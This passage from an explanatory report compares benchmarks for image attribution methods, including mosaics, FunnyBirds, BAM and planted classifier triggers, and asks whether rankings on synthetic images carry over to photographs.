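They therefore built a version in which the network processes each quarter separately and has a separate classifier for each one. The other three quarters can't affect that classifier's output, so any attribution to them is wrong. When they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the output. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole image, so it gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears.

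Gradient methods did almost perfectly on the separated mosaics, but this is nearly automatic because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero. On ordinary mosaics, their pixel-level maps were nearly as likely to highlight the wrong quarters as the right one. Two of these methods, including Integrated Gradients, did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer that Grad-CAM uses. Some of Grad-CAM's lead in other comparisons may therefore come from explaining only the end of the network, which is an easier task.

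Mosaics test only whether the attribution is in the right photograph. A map that highlights the lawn when the network used the dog's ear can still get the highest score, a limit that Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary mosaic is also out of distribution for a network trained only on single photographs.

### Hidden triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which makes it output a particular wrong label. Four are small pictures, such as a smiley, pasted onto a photograph. Four are styles, such as jaguar fur, applied to the whole image. The last four are ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which the network was trained to label "cicada".

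Each trigger was planted by altering only about one in every 3,000 training images or, for the ordinary objects, by relabelling one in 1,500. The small pictures then produced the planned answer 92–98% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31–43% of the time.

The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained the small pictures and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location. Most struggled to beat an edge detector. This result covers only the small pictures, because a style fills the whole photograph and has no specific location for a map to match.

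Attribution methods also need an image that already contains the trigger. Feature synthesis methods instead generate new images that strongly produce the wrong answer, in the hope that people can recognise the trigger in them. Casper and colleagues showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with images from the best single method and 49% with images from all nine methods. With the best method, they identified the fork 98% of the time but the jaguar fur only 1% of the time.

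### What planted features leave out

Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to associate a planted trigger unusually strongly with its intended answer, so the trigger may be easier to find than a natural fault. Many planted features, such as a watermark or a pasted dog, also have sharp edges and stand out from their surroundings, unlike the slope of a snout or the texture of fur. A method that responds mainly to conspicuous features could therefore do well on planted ones but miss the cues that networks normally use. The fork is more realistic because nobody pasted it in, but the network responds to it less than half the time.

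The correct explanation for the rest of the photograph is still unknown. BAM doesn't show which part of a bamboo forest the scene network uses. The coin tosses make the birds useless for predicting the label, so that test can't show how well a method explains a network that recognises terns by their beaks. Adding more marks wouldn't solve this, because researchers can only plant features that someone has already thought of.

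### Whether benchmarks choose the same winners

The choice of benchmark affects which explanation method comes first. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared sixteen synthetic image benchmarks, including CLEVR-XAI, SMERF, FunnyBirds, BAM and several kinds of mosaic, and found no consensus on the best method. Some methods never came first, which the researchers see as a possible sign of unreliability.

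Both findings are weaker than they seem. The benchmarks tested different methods, so no method could have won all of them. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM were each tested in eleven of the sixteen, RISE in four and TCAV in one. Some of the papers named no winner. The benchmarks tested about eight methods on average. If each winner had been picked at random, a method tested in eight benchmarks would have had a 34% chance of never coming first.

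The benchmarks also differ in their networks, images, scoring formulas and definitions of a correct answer, so we can't tell from their disagreement which of these matters most. Finding out requires scoring the same methods on both synthetic images and real photographs.

### The same methods on rendered birds and photographs

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. The same researchers made FunnyBirds, and they adapted its removal test to ImageNet photographs. They divide a photograph into 16 patches, delete one at a time and record how far the network's score for the correct class falls. They then rank the patches by the size of this drop and compare that ranking with the one given by the saliency map. A perfect match scores 1, and a random order scores 0 on average.

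Photographs with a missing patch would normally be out of distribution, so the network is first trained further on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the photograph, so the network can't learn the class from the shape of the hole, as it can under ROAR. Filling the patch with random values or a blurred image, instead of the usual constant colour, gave almost the same ranking of methods (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, respectively).

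The extra training changes the network being explained. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, the main network tested, from 42% to 54% when the most damaging patch was missing, so the network may now rely more on redundant clues. The change is probably modest, because the retrained network's confidence in the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between two different standard networks. Like FunnyBirds, the test deletes one piece at a time, so it can underrate the importance of each ear when either one is enough to identify the animal.

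The table shows some of the results, and higher is better in every column. The last column comes from the ordinary deletion test, without extra training. A random order would score about 0.5 on FunnyBirds.

| Method | FunnyBirds | Photographs, single patches | Photographs, ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.587 | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.576 | 0.131 | 0.480 |
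| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.562 | 0.255 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.236 | 0.537 |
| Gradient | 0.517 | 0.127 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.479 | 0.049 | 0.224 |

The paper lists scores for 19 methods on both FunnyBirds and photographs but doesn't report how well the two rankings agree. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated for this report, is 0.67. In 72% of pairs of methods, the one that did better on the birds also did better on the photographs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

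This is encouraging, but 19 methods is a small sample, and many are variants of one another. Even if they were all independent, the correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.9. The two tests also share a scoring idea, which probably makes them agree more than two unrelated benchmarks would.

The two rankings on photographs agree less, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Both use the same images, so the difference must come from how the tests score a map. In this comparison, changing the scoring rule altered the ranking more than replacing photographs with rendered birds did.

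One cause of the disagreement between the tests is how the maps treat negative values. The ordinary deletion test always scored maps higher when they ignored the sign of the attribution, while the single-patch test scored signed maps higher for the better methods. By the end of an ordinary deletion test, most of the photograph is gone, but the map is still the one computed for the complete photograph. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the map after each deletion, signed versions of Integrated Gradients and a related method moved to the top of the ranking.

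Only some results on FunnyBirds carried over to ImageNet photographs. Maps for VGG16 scored higher than maps for ResNet-50 on both datasets. But Integrated Gradients did best with a black baseline on FunnyBirds and a uniform one on ImageNet, so someone who chose the baseline using FunnyBirds would have chosen the wrong one for ImageNet.

### Whether a failure counts for more than a success

Yang and Kim do not guarantee that success on BAM carries over to ordinary photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. The argument is reasonable if good methods rarely fail the easy test.

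For example, suppose half of all methods work on photographs. Methods that work pass the easy test 95% of the time, and methods that don't work pass it 60% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a method works from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. But if some quirk of the easy test makes working methods fail 40% of the time too, a failure leaves the chance at 50%.

The scores from Hesse and colleagues allow a rough check of whether low ranks on synthetic images carry over to photographs better than high ones. The two lowest methods on FunnyBirds were also the two lowest on photographs, but both use SmoothGrad, so they hardly count as separate cases. The three methods just above them on FunnyBirds came 8th, 9th and 11th of 19 on photographs, while the top four came 1st, 4th, 5th and 7th. In these rankings, high ranks carried over at least as well as low ones. This doesn't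 refute Yang and Kim, who were thinking of outright failure, but it gives no support for treating a low rank on synthetic images as more informative than a high one.

### When black pixels decide the score

One quirk of easy tests affects methods that multiply the gradient by the input. The simplest is called input-times-gradient, and its attribution for pixel $i$ is

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

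A pixel whose value is 0 gets no attribution, as with the heart rate of 0 in XAI-Units. Integrated Gradients also gives no attribution to any pixel that equals its baseline.

A simple example is a network that adds up the brightness inside a shape and subtracts the brightness of an equal number of pixels around it, so its weights are $+1$ inside and $-1$ outside. For a white shape (1) on a black background (0), input-times-gradient assigns 1 to each inside pixel and 0 to each outside pixel. If the shape is the correct explanation, this map has a perfect IMA of 1.

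The same picture can also be stored with white as 0 and black as 1, with the weights reversed so that the network still makes the same decision about every picture. Input-times-gradient then gives 0 to the shape and 1 to the pixels around it, so its IMA drops to 0. The plain gradient has an IMA of 0.5 with either encoding.

Whether a method passes can therefore depend on which colour gets the value 0. *Feature salience* found a related effect on photographs, where the methods gave watermarks much less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels. This dependence on how colours are numbered may also help explain why Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object in SMERF. With a black baseline, a black background gets no attribution, so all of it must fall on the objects. If so, the method scored lower on stadium photographs partly because it lost the advantage that the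 black background had given it.

Few pixels in a photograph have a value of exactly 0, and programs often subtract the average colour first, which makes black a negative number. A method could therefore do better on photographs if it failed a test because the shapes were black on white, or worse if it passed because the background was black.

Knowing why a method passed or failed therefore helps in judging whether the result applies to photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of a class in the mosaics because of how it averages gradients, and it does the same averaging on a photograph of two dogs, so that failure is likely to carry over. Success can carry over for a similar reason. BagNet came first on FunnyBirds and scored 0.797 in the single-patch test on photographs, compared with 0.255 for the best method that works with any network. Both tests remove one piece at a time, which suits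 a network that adds up separate patches.
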